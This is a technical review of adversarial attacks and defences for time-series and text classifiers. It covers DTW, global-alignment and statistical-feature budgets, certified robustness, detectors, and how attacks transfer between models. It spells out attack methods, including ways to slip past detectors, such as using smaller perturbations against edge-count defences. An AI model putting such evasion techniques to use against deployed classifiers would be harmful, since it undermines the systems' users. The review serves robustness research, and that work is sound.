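### Can a Euclidean budget reach another class?

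Part of their evidence comes from WISDM, a collection of phone-sensor recordings of people's activities. Some WISDM series from different classes are no more than 2 apart in L2 distance, but FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series.

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) reports similar results for other datasets. In Chlorine Concentration, some series from different classes are at most 0.3 apart, about the size of the average FGSM perturbation at a budget of 0.3. In a set of body-movement recordings, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed at least one value by 1.5 or more in some series, while many pairs of series from different classes differed by less than that at every point.

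Budgets this large can't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. But these are the closest pairs, so they aren't typical. A WISDM series has 600 values (three channels of 200), so an L2 distance of 2 is only about 0.08 per value. Such pairs may be nearly motionless recordings of sitting and standing, which would be hard to tell apart under any measure. An attack also isn't designed to reproduce a real series from the other class, so its result needn't resemble one.

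The observation isn't evidence for using DTW either, because DTW is never larger than the squared L2 distance. Any two series from different classes that are within the Euclidean budget are also within the corresponding DTW budget. For example, two series within an L2 distance of 2 are also within a DTW distance of 4. DTW would be the better choice if attacks succeeded at DTW distances well below those that separate the classes, but the team didn't report that comparison.

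They did map the Synthetic Control dataset using multi-dimensional scaling, which draws each series as a point and keeps the distances between points close to those between the series. The classes overlapped less with DTW than with L2, but this dataset is a favourable case, since 1-NN DTW classifies about 99% of it correctly. In the team's own results on series with several channels, 1-NN DTW was right on 56% of the Epilepsy dataset and 63% of Heartbeat, compared with 95% and 70% for a convolutional network. These results don't directly test whether small changes under DTW preserve the class, because the nearest training series may be further away than any sensible limit on the attack would allow. Still, they suggest that closeness under DTW is weak evidence of a shared class on some datasets.

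### How DTW-AR works

The team's attack, DTW-AR, looks for a series x′ that the network assigns to a chosen target class. With squared differences as the cost of each matched pair, it minimises

max(highest other score − target score, −5) + α₁ · cost(P) − α₂ · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

The first term is a classification loss like the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack, except that it keeps falling until the target class leads by 5 points, instead of stopping when the scores are level. The second term is the distance between x′ and the original series x along an alignment path P. The third rewards point-by-point distance from the original, which pushes the search towards series that a Euclidean attack would miss.

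The attack picks a random path P at the start and keeps it throughout, whereas an exact method would have to find the best path again after every attack step. For a Heartbeat recording with 405 time steps, the exact method fills a table of 164,025 cells, while a fixed path contains at most 809 pairs. With a fixed path, the computation per attack step therefore grows in proportion to the length of the series instead of its square, which greatly reduces the total computation in an attack that can take 5,000 steps. A different random path can also lead to a different adversarial example.

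Some paths match a single point with a long stretch of the other series. The team found that one such path produced a series that no longer resembled the original, so they excluded paths that run close to the corners of the DTW table. This precaution is sensible, but it implies that a small alignment distance doesn't guarantee similarity.

The attacks used α₁ = α₂ = 0.5, so the third term cancels the second for any point that the path matches only with the point at the same position in the other series. The attack can change such a point by any amount without raising the loss, although starting the search from the original series may keep these changes moderate in practice.

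### What did the attack achieve?

With access to the network, DTW-AR succeeded on every series in the five main test datasets, for any target class. This is weak evidence that small changes are enough, because an attack that can change a series by any amount can usually reach any class. The paper's definition of an adversarial example includes a budget δ, but the algorithm doesn't take one as input, and the team doesn't report a value for it.

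Examples made with the third term fooled adversarially trained networks more often than those made without it. The team takes this as evidence of blind spots outside the Euclidean neighbourhood. Larger changes could have the same effect, and the results can't rule that out because they don't include the sizes of the changes.

The attack produced varied examples when the team ran it on the same series with different paths. Depending on the dataset, between 87% and 93% of the results differed from all the others by an L2 distance of more than 0.1. However, a Heartbeat recording has 61 channels and about 24,700 values, so a distance of 0.1 averages less than 0.001 per value, and two examples could exceed this threshold yet look identical on a plot.

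The team also used DTW-AR for adversarial training. For comparison, they trained networks on series with random stretches that weren't designed to fool any classifier. The table gives accuracy on unaltered series and on DTW-AR's examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, unaltered | DTW-AR training, unaltered | Random-stretch training, DTW-AR examples | DTW-AR training, DTW-AR examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
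| AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 29% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| ERing | 94% | 96% | 43% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 75% | 20% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 52% | 92% |

Accuracy on unaltered series rose on four of the five datasets, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The largest rise, from 70% to 75% on Heartbeat, is not very impressive, because more than 70% of the Heartbeat recordings belong to one of two classes and a classifier that always chose that class would do about as well as the ordinary network. The test set has about 200 recordings, so five percentage points is about ten recordings.

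The results in the last column look too good, since after DTW-AR training the Heartbeat network classified 96% of the altered series correctly but only 75% of the unaltered ones. The tests apparently reused examples that had fooled the original network instead of generating new attacks on the retrained one. The attack may also leave a recognisable trace. With only two classes, a network that detects which class the attack pushed a series towards can infer that the other label is correct, without using the underlying signal.

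Training with each of FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy on unaltered series for at least one dataset. The team attributes this to altered series that had changed class but kept their old labels. That may have happened, but the drop alone isn't evidence of wrong labels, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images in CIFAR-10, where most altered images still match their labels.

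Networks retrained with DTW-AR resisted FGSM and PGD, but this isn't strong evidence for the method either, because the team kept both attacks to budgets below 1. On WISDM, the attacks had needed budgets of at least 2 to succeed on most series.

### Is a larger set of changes a better one?

The main theoretical argument for DTW is that it allows more adversarial examples. DTW can match two series point by point, as squared L2 does, so a DTW budget allows every series that a squared L2 budget of the same size allows, and usually others. The theorem that it always allows others is wrong for a flat series, where stretching changes nothing and the two measures agree.

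At the same numerical budget, DTW allows every series that Euclidean distance allows, and more. This doesn't make DTW a better measure, since doubling an L2 budget also allows more series. It matters whether the additional series keep their correct labels. Switching to DTW at the same budget also can't remove any invalid examples, because any series within the Euclidean budget whose correct class has changed is also within the DTW budget.

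The additional series are mainly stretched and shifted ones, and some of them cost nothing. Consider a simplified heartbeat with a large wave followed by a small one:

x = (0, 5, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0)
x′ = (0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0)

The DTW distance is 0, although the gap between the waves has grown from one reading to three and the squared L2 distance is 8. Doctors use intervals between waves to diagnose some heart conditions, so an attack limited to a DTW distance of 0 could still change the correct label. A stretch keeps the distance at exactly 0 only if the series has repeated values, such as the zeros here. In a smooth series without repeated values, a similar stretch would still produce only a small DTW distance.

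Whether a stretch is harmless can depend on how a dataset stores the signal. If a handwriting dataset records the position of the pen, drawing part of a letter more slowly leaves its shape unchanged. Character Trajectories, one of the datasets used by Belkhouja and Doppa, records the pen's velocity instead. Upward velocities of (1, 1, 0, 0) move the pen two units, while (1, 1, 1, 0) moves it three. The DTW distance between these two series is 0, but enough stretching of this kind could turn an "n" into an "h".

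Food spectra are a poor fit for DTW altogether, because the wavelength at which a peak appears helps to identify the substance.

### Is the random path as good as the best one?

The total distance along any one alignment path is at least the DTW distance, so an attacker who keeps the distance along a random path below a limit also keeps the DTW distance below it. This bound justifies using a fixed path when the attack minimises only the distance along that path.

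The team also states that the bound is tight. According to their second theorem, once the attack has minimised the cost of the random path, that path has the lowest cost of any path, so its cost equals the DTW distance. The proof in the appendix assumes that minimising the total cost also minimises the cost of each pair separately. This assumption fails when the path matches one point of the altered series with two different values, since the point can't equal both.

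A series of three points is enough to show the problem. Take x = (0, 1, 0), call the altered series (a, b, c), and use the path (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (3,3), where the first number in each pair is a position in x. The cost is

a² + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)² + c²

The distance along the random path is lowest at (0.5, 1, 0), where it is 0.5. Matching the same two series point by point gives 0.25, which is their DTW distance, so the random path gives twice the true distance.

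The same problem occurs with absolute differences instead of squared ones. The lowest possible total along this path is then 1, and the unaltered series is one of the series that reach it, although its DTW distance from itself is 0.

The theorem may still be roughly right in many cases. On ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, the best path moved close to the random path as the attack progressed. The error also isn't dangerous, because the path cost can be higher than the DTW distance but never lower. But contrary to the team's claim, minimising that cost isn't equivalent to minimising DTW, and the attack may miss smaller changes.

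### Statistical features as a budget

The attack of Belkhouja and Doppa, TSA-STAT, doesn't compare two series point by point or align them. Instead, it limits how far an attack may change summary statistics, calculated separately for each channel:

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for each statistic Sᵢ

The attack limits changes to the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how common extreme values are). The root mean square adds no further limit once the mean and standard deviation are fixed, because its square is the sum of their squares. An attack on a single-channel series of 166 points therefore has three independent limits on 166 values.

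None of these statistics depends on the order of the values. The series (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) have the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, so a budget of zero permits a complete reversal. On Synthetic Control, which has separate classes for rising and falling trends, a reversal can change the correct label, though an attack is unlikely to find an exact reversal.

Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which depends on order because it compares a series with a delayed copy of itself, but left it out of their final sets of statistics. They chose statistics by how well the attack could satisfy the limits, which doesn't test whether those limits preserve the label.

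TSA-STAT changes a series with a polynomial that has separate coefficients for every position. Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem that this allows more adversarial examples than adding a perturbation. For a single series, it allows no more, because adding a suitable amount at each position can already produce any series of the same length. The polynomial is more useful when the attacker wants one formula that works on many series.

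Training on TSA-STAT's examples raised one network's accuracy on unaltered Synthetic Control series from 90% to 97%, and another's on Chlorine Concentration from 83% to 96%. These gains are larger than DTW-AR's. The examples can be useful training data even though the budget that produced them would allow a series to be reversed, so better accuracy after training is weak evidence that a budget preserves labels.

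### Counting every alignment

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, replaced DTW with a measure based on the global alignment kernel (GAK). The kernel comes from *A kernel for time series based on global alignments* (Cuturi, Vert and colleagues, 2007), where it served to compare spoken utterances. DTW uses only the cheapest alignment, while GAK adds up contributions from all of them:

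k(x, x′) = Σ over all paths P of exp(−cost(P)/ν)
D(x, x′) = −ν · log k(x, x′)

Paths with lower total cost contribute more to the sum. As ν approaches zero, the lowest-cost path dominates and D approaches DTW. Unlike DTW, D is differentiable everywhere if the cost of each pair is, which makes it easier to use in training.

The GAK distance D is never larger than the DTW distance, so any change allowed under a DTW limit is also allowed under the same GAK limit, including the stretched heartbeat and the lengthened pen stroke. Allowing more changes does not make GAK a better measure than DTW, and it does not by itself make DTW a better measure than L2.

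A limit on the GAK distance D is also hard to interpret, because identical series don't have a distance of zero. Two identical flat series of 60 points can be aligned in about 10⁴⁴ ways with no mismatch, which makes D about −101ν. For a series with large jumps between neighbouring points, the distance from itself is close to zero. The same limit on D would therefore allow different amounts of change in different series. This matters less in the team's training method, RO-TS, which subtracts a multiple of D from the loss instead of setting a fixed limit.

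Belkhouja and colleagues ran the same training method, RO-TS, with GAK and with L2, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two measures. Networks trained with GAK were clearly more accurate under attack on three datasets, including ECG5000 and RacketSports, and about as accurate on Synthetic Control. But the attacks were FGSM, PGD and random noise, none of which deliberately stretches a series. The two measures also have different scales, so one version may have trained on larger changes than the other. The results are a good reason to try GAK in training, but they don't show that a GAK budget preserves labels better than an L2 budget.

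### Limits on how far a series can shift

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026), the latest work in this line, uses DTW budgets for anomaly detectors, which flag unusual stretches of a signal. Its robustness proofs cover sequences of 50 steps and let a point match only points up to four steps away. This rules out the longest shifts, but how long four steps last depends on how often the sensor records. They last four hours for an electricity meter that records hourly and a fiftieth of a second for a device that takes 200 readings a second.

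Liu and colleagues repeat the argument that DTW attacks are more effective because they can choose from a larger set of changes. With a DTW budget of 1.0, an attack lowered one detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084 on the UCR-1 dataset and from 0.896 to 0.694 on MSL. They don't report checking whether the altered sequences still contained the original anomalies. That check is especially important because the timing itself can be the anomaly, as when a heartbeat comes too early. A stretch that moves the beat back to its normal place may remove the anomaly instead of hiding it from the detector.

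Wang and colleagues instead use a camouflage coefficient, which measures whether an altered series is still closer to its original class than to the wrong one. This addresses the label more directly than any limit on the change does. However, they measure the distance to the average series of each class, and averaging works badly when events vary in timing. If half the series in a class have a spike of height 5 at the third point and the rest have it at the fourth, the average has two spikes of 2.5, which no real member of the class has. Aligning the series before averaging would avoid this but would again ignore timing.

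Gu and colleagues kept the L2 budget and restricted where and how fast a series may change. They also proved that a step along the gradient beats an FGSM step of the same L2 size. This result helps an attacker who has already chosen L2, but it isn't evidence that L2 is the right choice.

### What should people label?

None of the studies that propose DTW, GAK or statistical budgets reports asking people whether altered series keep their labels. A useful test could be fairly small. People would need to label only the series that are far from the original by L2 but close by DTW, because the two measures differ only on those.

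The test would need a second group of altered series with the same L2 distances but high DTW distances, for example series with changed values instead of changed timing. The labellers should see each series on its own, mixed with unaltered ones, and be allowed to answer "can't tell". If they gave the original label to the stretched series much more often than to the second group, that would support DTW for this kind of data. If they gave it equally often to both groups, DTW would have added no useful information beyond L2.

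The same labellers could judge the other budgets. Series with the same values in a different order would test the statistical limits. Comparing DTW with GAK would require series that are close to the original under one measure but not the other. The sample should also include altered series that don't fool the classifier, so that the result reflects the budget and not one network's weaknesses.

Handwritten letters would be an easy place to start, because almost anyone can label them once a program has drawn the letter from the recorded data, whereas heartbeats would need cardiologists to label them. In both cases, researchers could widen the alignment window one step at a time until people start to change their answers. That would give each dataset its own limit on timing. DTW-AR instead rules out extreme paths by a general rule, and Liu and colleagues use the same four-step limit for every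 dataset by default.

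## Do defences developed for images protect text and time-series classifiers?

A defence can look strong because nobody has designed an attack against it. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted at a major 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place, and thirteen other defences soon afterwards. A proper test therefore needs an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Researchers haven't tested most time-series defences this way.

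### Does adversarial training cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's clean accuracy, by an average of 7.6 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 models, but it has often raised the accuracy of text classifiers. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2017) trained classifiers on word embeddings with small gradient-based changes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) refined this method in *FreeLB*. Both teams found higher accuracy on ordinary text.

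A likely reason is that the altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, since such a small step almost never reaches another word. Training on them discourages the model from relying on accidental details of the training texts, but never requires it to treat two real texts alike. The same kind of training does require an image model to treat different images alike, because every point within the pixel budget is a possible image.

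Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training a character-level news classifier on altered embeddings protected it less against real edits than training it on actual letter flips. With ordinary training, the classifier misclassified 8.3% of unaltered texts, and their letter-flipping attack succeeded 98.2% of the time. Training on altered embeddings reduced these figures to 8.0% and 87.4%, and training on flips reduced them to 7.7% and 69.3%. Even after training on flips, an attacker who could use the retrained network's gradients still usually succeeded.

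Word substitutions are harder to cover with training examples, because even a short sentence has far too many possible versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added reviews with random word substitutions to the training data, which raised accuracy under attack on IMDB from 8% to 35%. Retraining on AddSent's sentences was similarly limited, because it worked mainly on sentences of the same kind.

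For time series, Pialla and colleagues doubled each training set by adding examples from their smooth attack. The attack then succeeded less often on 122 of 128 datasets, and never on 72 of them. But they tested the defence only against the attack used in training.

Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, tested defences against six attacks, five of which were not used in training. One of the defences needs less computation and averages six networks. One network receives unaltered series, and the others receive series with random jitter, Gaussian noise, smoothing, deleted points or deleted stretches. The table gives the accuracy of InceptionTime networks across the UCR archive when each point can change by at most 0.1.

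| Attack | No defence | Training on PGD | Six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| Gradient method | 47.8% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.1% |

Training on PGD examples lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points, much less than Bunzel's average for CIFAR-10, and helped against all six attacks. It helped most against BIM, which is nearly the same attack as PGD, and least against SWAP, which works differently. The network still misclassified more than 40% of the series under every attack.

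The six networks did better against five of the attacks and took less than a third of the training time. Some of their advantage may come from averaging, which usually improves accuracy with or without an attack. Han didn't test this by comparing them with six ordinary networks.

A bigger problem is that an attacker who knows about the random alterations can average the gradient over many of them before each step. That could weaken the protection, which Han attributes to the attacker calculating a perturbation under one alteration and the classifier then applying another. The iterative attacks may already do some of this averaging, since they run for 1,000 steps and each step should meet a new alteration, but explicit averaging would be a better test of the defence.

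### Checking every allowed word at once

A certificate covers every change within the budget, including those made by unknown attacks. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method that image researchers also use, to certify classifiers against word substitution. The method replaces each input number with the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out the range of possible outputs.

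Suppose a one-word review says "good", and the attacker may change this to "fine" or "decent". The embeddings are (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1), so the first number lies between 0.5 and 1.0 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. The classifier calls the review positive if

score = 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.3

is above zero. The lowest possible score uses the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂:

2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

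This is positive, so none of the three words can change the answer. In a deeper network, the same calculation is repeated layer by layer. A longer text gets a separate range for every word, so the work grows with the number of words instead of the number of combinations.

The bound is lower than any real score because it combines the first number of "decent" with the second number of "fine", and no word has that embedding. The lowest real score is 0.3, for "fine". If the constant were −0.5 instead of −0.3, all three words would still score above zero, but the bound would be −0.1 and the method would give no certificate. This source of slack is absent for images under an L-infinity budget, because the ranges at the input contain only permitted images.

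Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the worst-case loss within these bounds low. Accuracy under attack on IMDB reached 75%, compared with 35% for a network trained on random substitutions. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the defence, but it doesn't cover inserted words or synonyms missing from the list of substitutes.

The list can't include everything. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that if any character may appear at any position, the ranges cover every text of that length and the method can't certify anything.

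### Deleting words instead of adding noise

Randomized smoothing provides the most widely used certificates for images. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, which limits how much the label counts can change.

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, so Huang and colleagues delete parts of the input at random. Each element disappears with probability p, and the classifier votes on what remains. If the deletions happen to remove everything the attacker edited, the original and altered inputs look the same. For r edits, this leads to the bound

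share of votes after the edits ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

where μ is the winning label's share of the votes on the original. The label can't change while its share stays above one half, so the certified edit distance is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The bound covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, although the defence itself only deletes.

If the defence deletes 90% of the input (p = 0.9) and the predicted class gets 99% of the votes, the prediction is certified against up to six edits (r = 6). Even a unanimous vote wouldn't raise this to seven. Certifying robustness to even one edit requires deleting at least half of the input, and certifying it to 100 edits requires deleting more than 99%.

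Computer programs can apparently still be classified after most of their bytes are deleted. Huang and colleagues tested malware detectors that read a program's raw bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector, and the median certified distance was 137 bytes. That is close to the maximum of 138 for this deletion rate, but only about 0.06% of a typical file. With 99.9% deleted, the median rose to 688 bytes and accuracy fell to 83.7%.

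These certificates hold even if the attacker knows the model, the deletion scheme and the source of randomness, though sampling leaves a small chance of error. Huang and colleagues also ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and adapted the gradient-based ones to the random deletions. Four of the six attacks succeeded less often against their detector.

At a deletion rate of 90%, a short review of 20 words keeps only two on average. Certifying two edits requires a deletion rate of at least 71%, which leaves at most about six words. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the method to text by deleting tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the input's length, which improves the balance between accuracy and certified distance when lengths vary.

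A certificate for text can also guarantee a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier is certified for one-word changes to "He likes cat", it must give all three sentences the same label. A larger certified radius therefore isn't always better, because it can guarantee overstability, where the label stays the same even though the meaning has changed.

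### Certifying an edit distance without sampling

Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the vote with a limit on how much one character edit can change the network's scores. If the correct class leads by 2.5 points and no single edit can reduce the lead by more than 1, then no two edits can change the answer. They calculate the limit by multiplying together the largest effect each layer can have, and train the network to keep those effects small.

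Edit distance compares characters, but after the network's first layer a text is a sequence of lists of real numbers. The method therefore measures changes inside the network with the edit distance with real penalty (ERP), an elastic measure for time series. The bounds for the layers after the first hold for any sequence of numbers, so the method should also be able to certify convolutional time-series classifiers under ERP, though the experiments cover only text.

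For each dataset, the table shows the version of their network with the most texts certified as robust to one edit. The third column gives accuracy under Charmer, a strong character-level attack.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Attack with one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews, one sentence) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
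| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On AG News, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also checked every possible one-character edit, up to 85,686 per text. The network withstood all of them on 62.1% of the texts, so the certificate missed more than a third of the texts that were safe. The certificate took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the full check. The fake-news results are much better, but they cover only 50 texts, all of them long, and one character matters less in a long text.

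The method substantially lowers clean accuracy. The same kind of network reached 86% to 89% on SST-2 with ordinary training, but the method could then certify nothing. The method also does not cover transformers, the design behind BERT and current language models. One obstacle is the tokenizer, since changing one character can change how the whole word splits into tokens.

### Is there a certificate for dynamic time warping?

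Liu and colleagues published the first such certificate in May 2026, for anomaly detectors, and left classifiers to future work. Certificates for time-series classifiers use other measures. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) builds on randomized smoothing, and *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) borrows an image certificate based on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of a signal has to move and how far.

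Liu and colleagues begin by adding Gaussian noise, as is done for images. This certifies that the detector's decision stays the same for every series within some L2 distance r of the original. They then need a DTW distance small enough that every series within it is also within L2 distance r.

For this they use the Keogh bound, a quick underestimate of DTW. Around each point of the original series, it draws a band from the lowest to the highest value within four steps. Another series costs nothing as long as it stays inside the band. Let Δᵢ be the distance from point i to the further edge of its band, M the largest Δᵢ, and R the square root of the sum of the squared Δᵢ. On the scale of the square root of DTW, their certified radius is

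0 if r ≤ R
√(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R

A series inside the band can be as far as R from the original in L2 distance while its Keogh bound is still zero, so the method gives no certificate unless r exceeds R. For a window of 50 points, R is 0.71 if every Δᵢ is 0.1 and 1.41 if every Δᵢ is 0.2. With the default noise and 1,000 noisy copies, r can't exceed about 1.2, so the second window gets no certificate. A flat window with one spike of height 5 in the middle has an R of 15. The method therefore suits slowly changing signals much better than spiky ones such as heartbeats.

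The formula for r > R also appears to be wrong. For the 50-point series 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and so on, with r = 1, it gives a radius of 0.61. The series 0.15, −0.05, 0.15, −0.05 and so on falls within that radius, at a DTW distance of 0.41, because shifting it by one step aligns the peaks. But its L2 distance is 1.06, which is outside the range certified by the noise. The largest radius the Keogh bound can support is r − R, or 0.29 here.

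This probably makes the reported radii, which averaged between 0.01 and 0.35, too large. It doesn't affect which windows have a certificate at all. The share of windows with one ranged from 11% to nearly 100%, depending on the dataset and detector.

Liu and colleagues also tested a DTW attack with a budget of 1.0, well beyond those radii. On UCR-1, their detector's F1 score under attack was 0.948, compared with 0.761 for a detector with an L2 certificate. They see this as a reason to prefer DTW certificates. However, their detector uses DTW only to calculate the radius, not to make decisions, so the difference must come from something else, such as how the two detectors combine the noisy scores.

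### Detecting altered series

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to reject altered inputs. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, turn the series into an image first. A recurrence plot is a square grid that shows the difference between the values at every pair of times:

R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

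A small perturbation appears in this plot as fine speckle. Two standard image filters then suppress or strengthen small details, which changes the speckle but barely changes the plot of an unaltered series. The detector summarises the original plot and the two filtered versions with two numbers each, and learns the usual range of these six numbers from unaltered series alone.

On the 85 datasets of the older UCR archive, this detector ranked above an earlier one against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a momentum variant of BIM. The ranks don't measure how many attacks it caught. Its settings also treat a tenth of the unaltered training series as outliers, which suggests a fairly high false-alarm rate.

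The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar left tests with an informed attacker, and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, to future work. Tests with an informed attacker are needed because an attack can follow the gradients of a classifier and a detector together, as the one by Sokerin and colleagues does.

*ReLATE* describes a system, ReLATE+, that uses attack detection to choose a classifier. It looks for unusual frequencies with a Fourier transform, which covers the whole series, and a wavelet transform, which can pick out short disturbances. It uses the results from whichever transform flags more series to label a batch of data as clean, partly attacked or fully attacked. The system then estimates the type of attack, finds the most similar of its stored datasets and selects the three network designs that best resisted that type of attack on that dataset.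 It trains them on the new data and keeps the best one.

The network ReLATE+ chose performed within about 2% of the best of the 14 designs, with 78% less computation. ReLATE+ also recognised 40 of 42 fully attacked batches, which came from seven attacks on each of six datasets. It classified the other two as partly attacked. Both came from DeepFool, an attack that looks for very small perturbations.

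The detection result has two weaknesses. On the BasicMotions dataset, the Fourier test flagged every unaltered series, so ReLATE+ classified the clean batch as fully attacked. Its seven correct results on that dataset are therefore not evidence that it can detect attacks, which leaves 33 correct out of 35. The attacks also targeted only the classifiers, not the frequency tests. An attacker who knew about those tests could try to avoid the frequencies they flag, for example with a smoother perturbation.

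### Using time-series methods to protect images

Oregi used dynamic time warping (DTW), a time-series method, to detect altered images. An edge detector marks the pixels where the colour changes sharply, and a threshold sets how sharp the change must be. Counting the marked pixels at 256 thresholds gives a series of 256 numbers for each colour channel. Perturbations that cover the whole image add many faint edges, which changes the shape of this series. Ordinary differences in contrast tend to stretch the series, and DTW mostly ignores stretching. A classifier trained only on series from unaltered images rejects an image if the series for any of its three channels looks unusual.

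The table shows the results on German traffic signs. An attack fails if the system rejects the image or still gives it its original label. The rival defence, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, compares the network's internal activity on the input image with its activity on training images.

| Attack | No defence | Edge counts | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 1.49% | 100% | 38.85% |
| FGSM | 5.47% | 100% | 54.22% |
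| PGD | 5.47% | 82.08% | 29.85% |
| JSMA (changes a few influential pixels) | 0% | 2.48% | 82.08% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.04% | 7.46% | 86.06% |

Counting edges works well for detecting changes spread over the whole image, but it almost completely misses the last two attacks, which concentrate their changes in small areas or around existing edges. The defence also rejected about a tenth of the unaltered traffic signs, which lowered accuracy on them from 91.9% to 83.6%.

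Even the 100% for BIM depends on an attacker who ignores the detector. The attacks had full access to the classifier, but none took the edge counts into account. For the comparison, Oregi also chose the attack settings that did the most damage to the unprotected classifier. This favours large perturbations, which are the easiest to detect.

Oregi tested BIM on photographs of house numbers with different limits on how much it could change each colour value. With a limit of 0.07, BIM fooled the protected system only 4.5% of the time. With a limit of 0.02, which is below the usual 8/255, it succeeded 72.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% without the defence. An attacker who knew about the edge counts could therefore get past them most of the time by making smaller changes.

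## Do attacks transfer between models as they do for images, and what do input length and model size change?

An adversarial example transfers if it fools a model other than the one it was made for. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* sorts cases by whether the two models differ in design or training data, in learning technique, or in task.

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer to other models but lose some of their effect. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Attacking it directly with seven steps of PGD lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. Images made to attack a separately trained copy lowered it to 64.2%, about 62% of the drop from the direct attack. Images made to attack an ordinarily trained network lowered it only to 86.0%.

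Transfer is even weaker if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which targeted examples didn't transfer between network designs. It also cites evidence that different models have similar boundaries between classes. An image that crosses one model's boundary may therefore cross another's too, though not necessarily into the same wrong class.

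### Inserted sentences transfer, searched words much less

Jia and Liang generated text to add to passages for each of four reading systems, then tested it on all four. AddSent picks the most harmful of up to five human-approved sentences, while AddAny searches for ten harmful words. On text generated for it, the single Match-LSTM network had an F1 score of 27.3% with AddSent and 7.6% with AddAny. The AddSent text transferred better to the other three systems, which scored 33% to 40% on it, compared with 54% to 61% on the AddAny text.

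The table averages the drop in F1 over all four systems.

| Attack | Drop on the system attacked | Drop on the other systems | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 44.3 points | 39.5 points | 89% |
| AddAny | 68.9 points | 24.5 points | 36% |

AddSent's 89% transfer rate mostly reflects a weakness that the systems share. Adding a random approved sentence (AddOneSent), chosen without querying any system, already lowers scores by 32.2 points on average. Choosing the worst sentence for a particular system lowers that system's score by another 12.1 points and the other systems' scores by another 7.2. About 60% of this extra drop therefore transfers, which happens to be close to the figure for the image network.

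AddAny relies far more on its search than AddSent does, and some of what it finds is specific to one network. Word lists made for an ensemble, which averages several networks, transferred better than those made for a single network of the same design. For example, lists made for the single BiDAF network lowered the single Match-LSTM's score to 58.4%, while lists made for the BiDAF ensemble lowered it to 48.8%. With AddSent, the Match-LSTM scored 32.7% whether the attack targeted the single BiDAF network or the ensemble.

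The questions that people wrote to make one copy of RoBERTa answer incorrectly also transferred partially to retrained copies, which did better on them than the original copy but still far worse than on ordinary questions.

### Transfer between time-series classifiers

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made adversarial time series for a ResNet and tested them on an FCN, another convolutional network. FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2 points on the ResNet and 38.2 on the FCN, so the drop on the FCN was 88% as large. BIM lowered accuracy by 56.9 and 42.8 points, so its drop on the FCN was 75% as large. BIM lost more of its effect than FGSM did on the second network, but it was the stronger attack on both.

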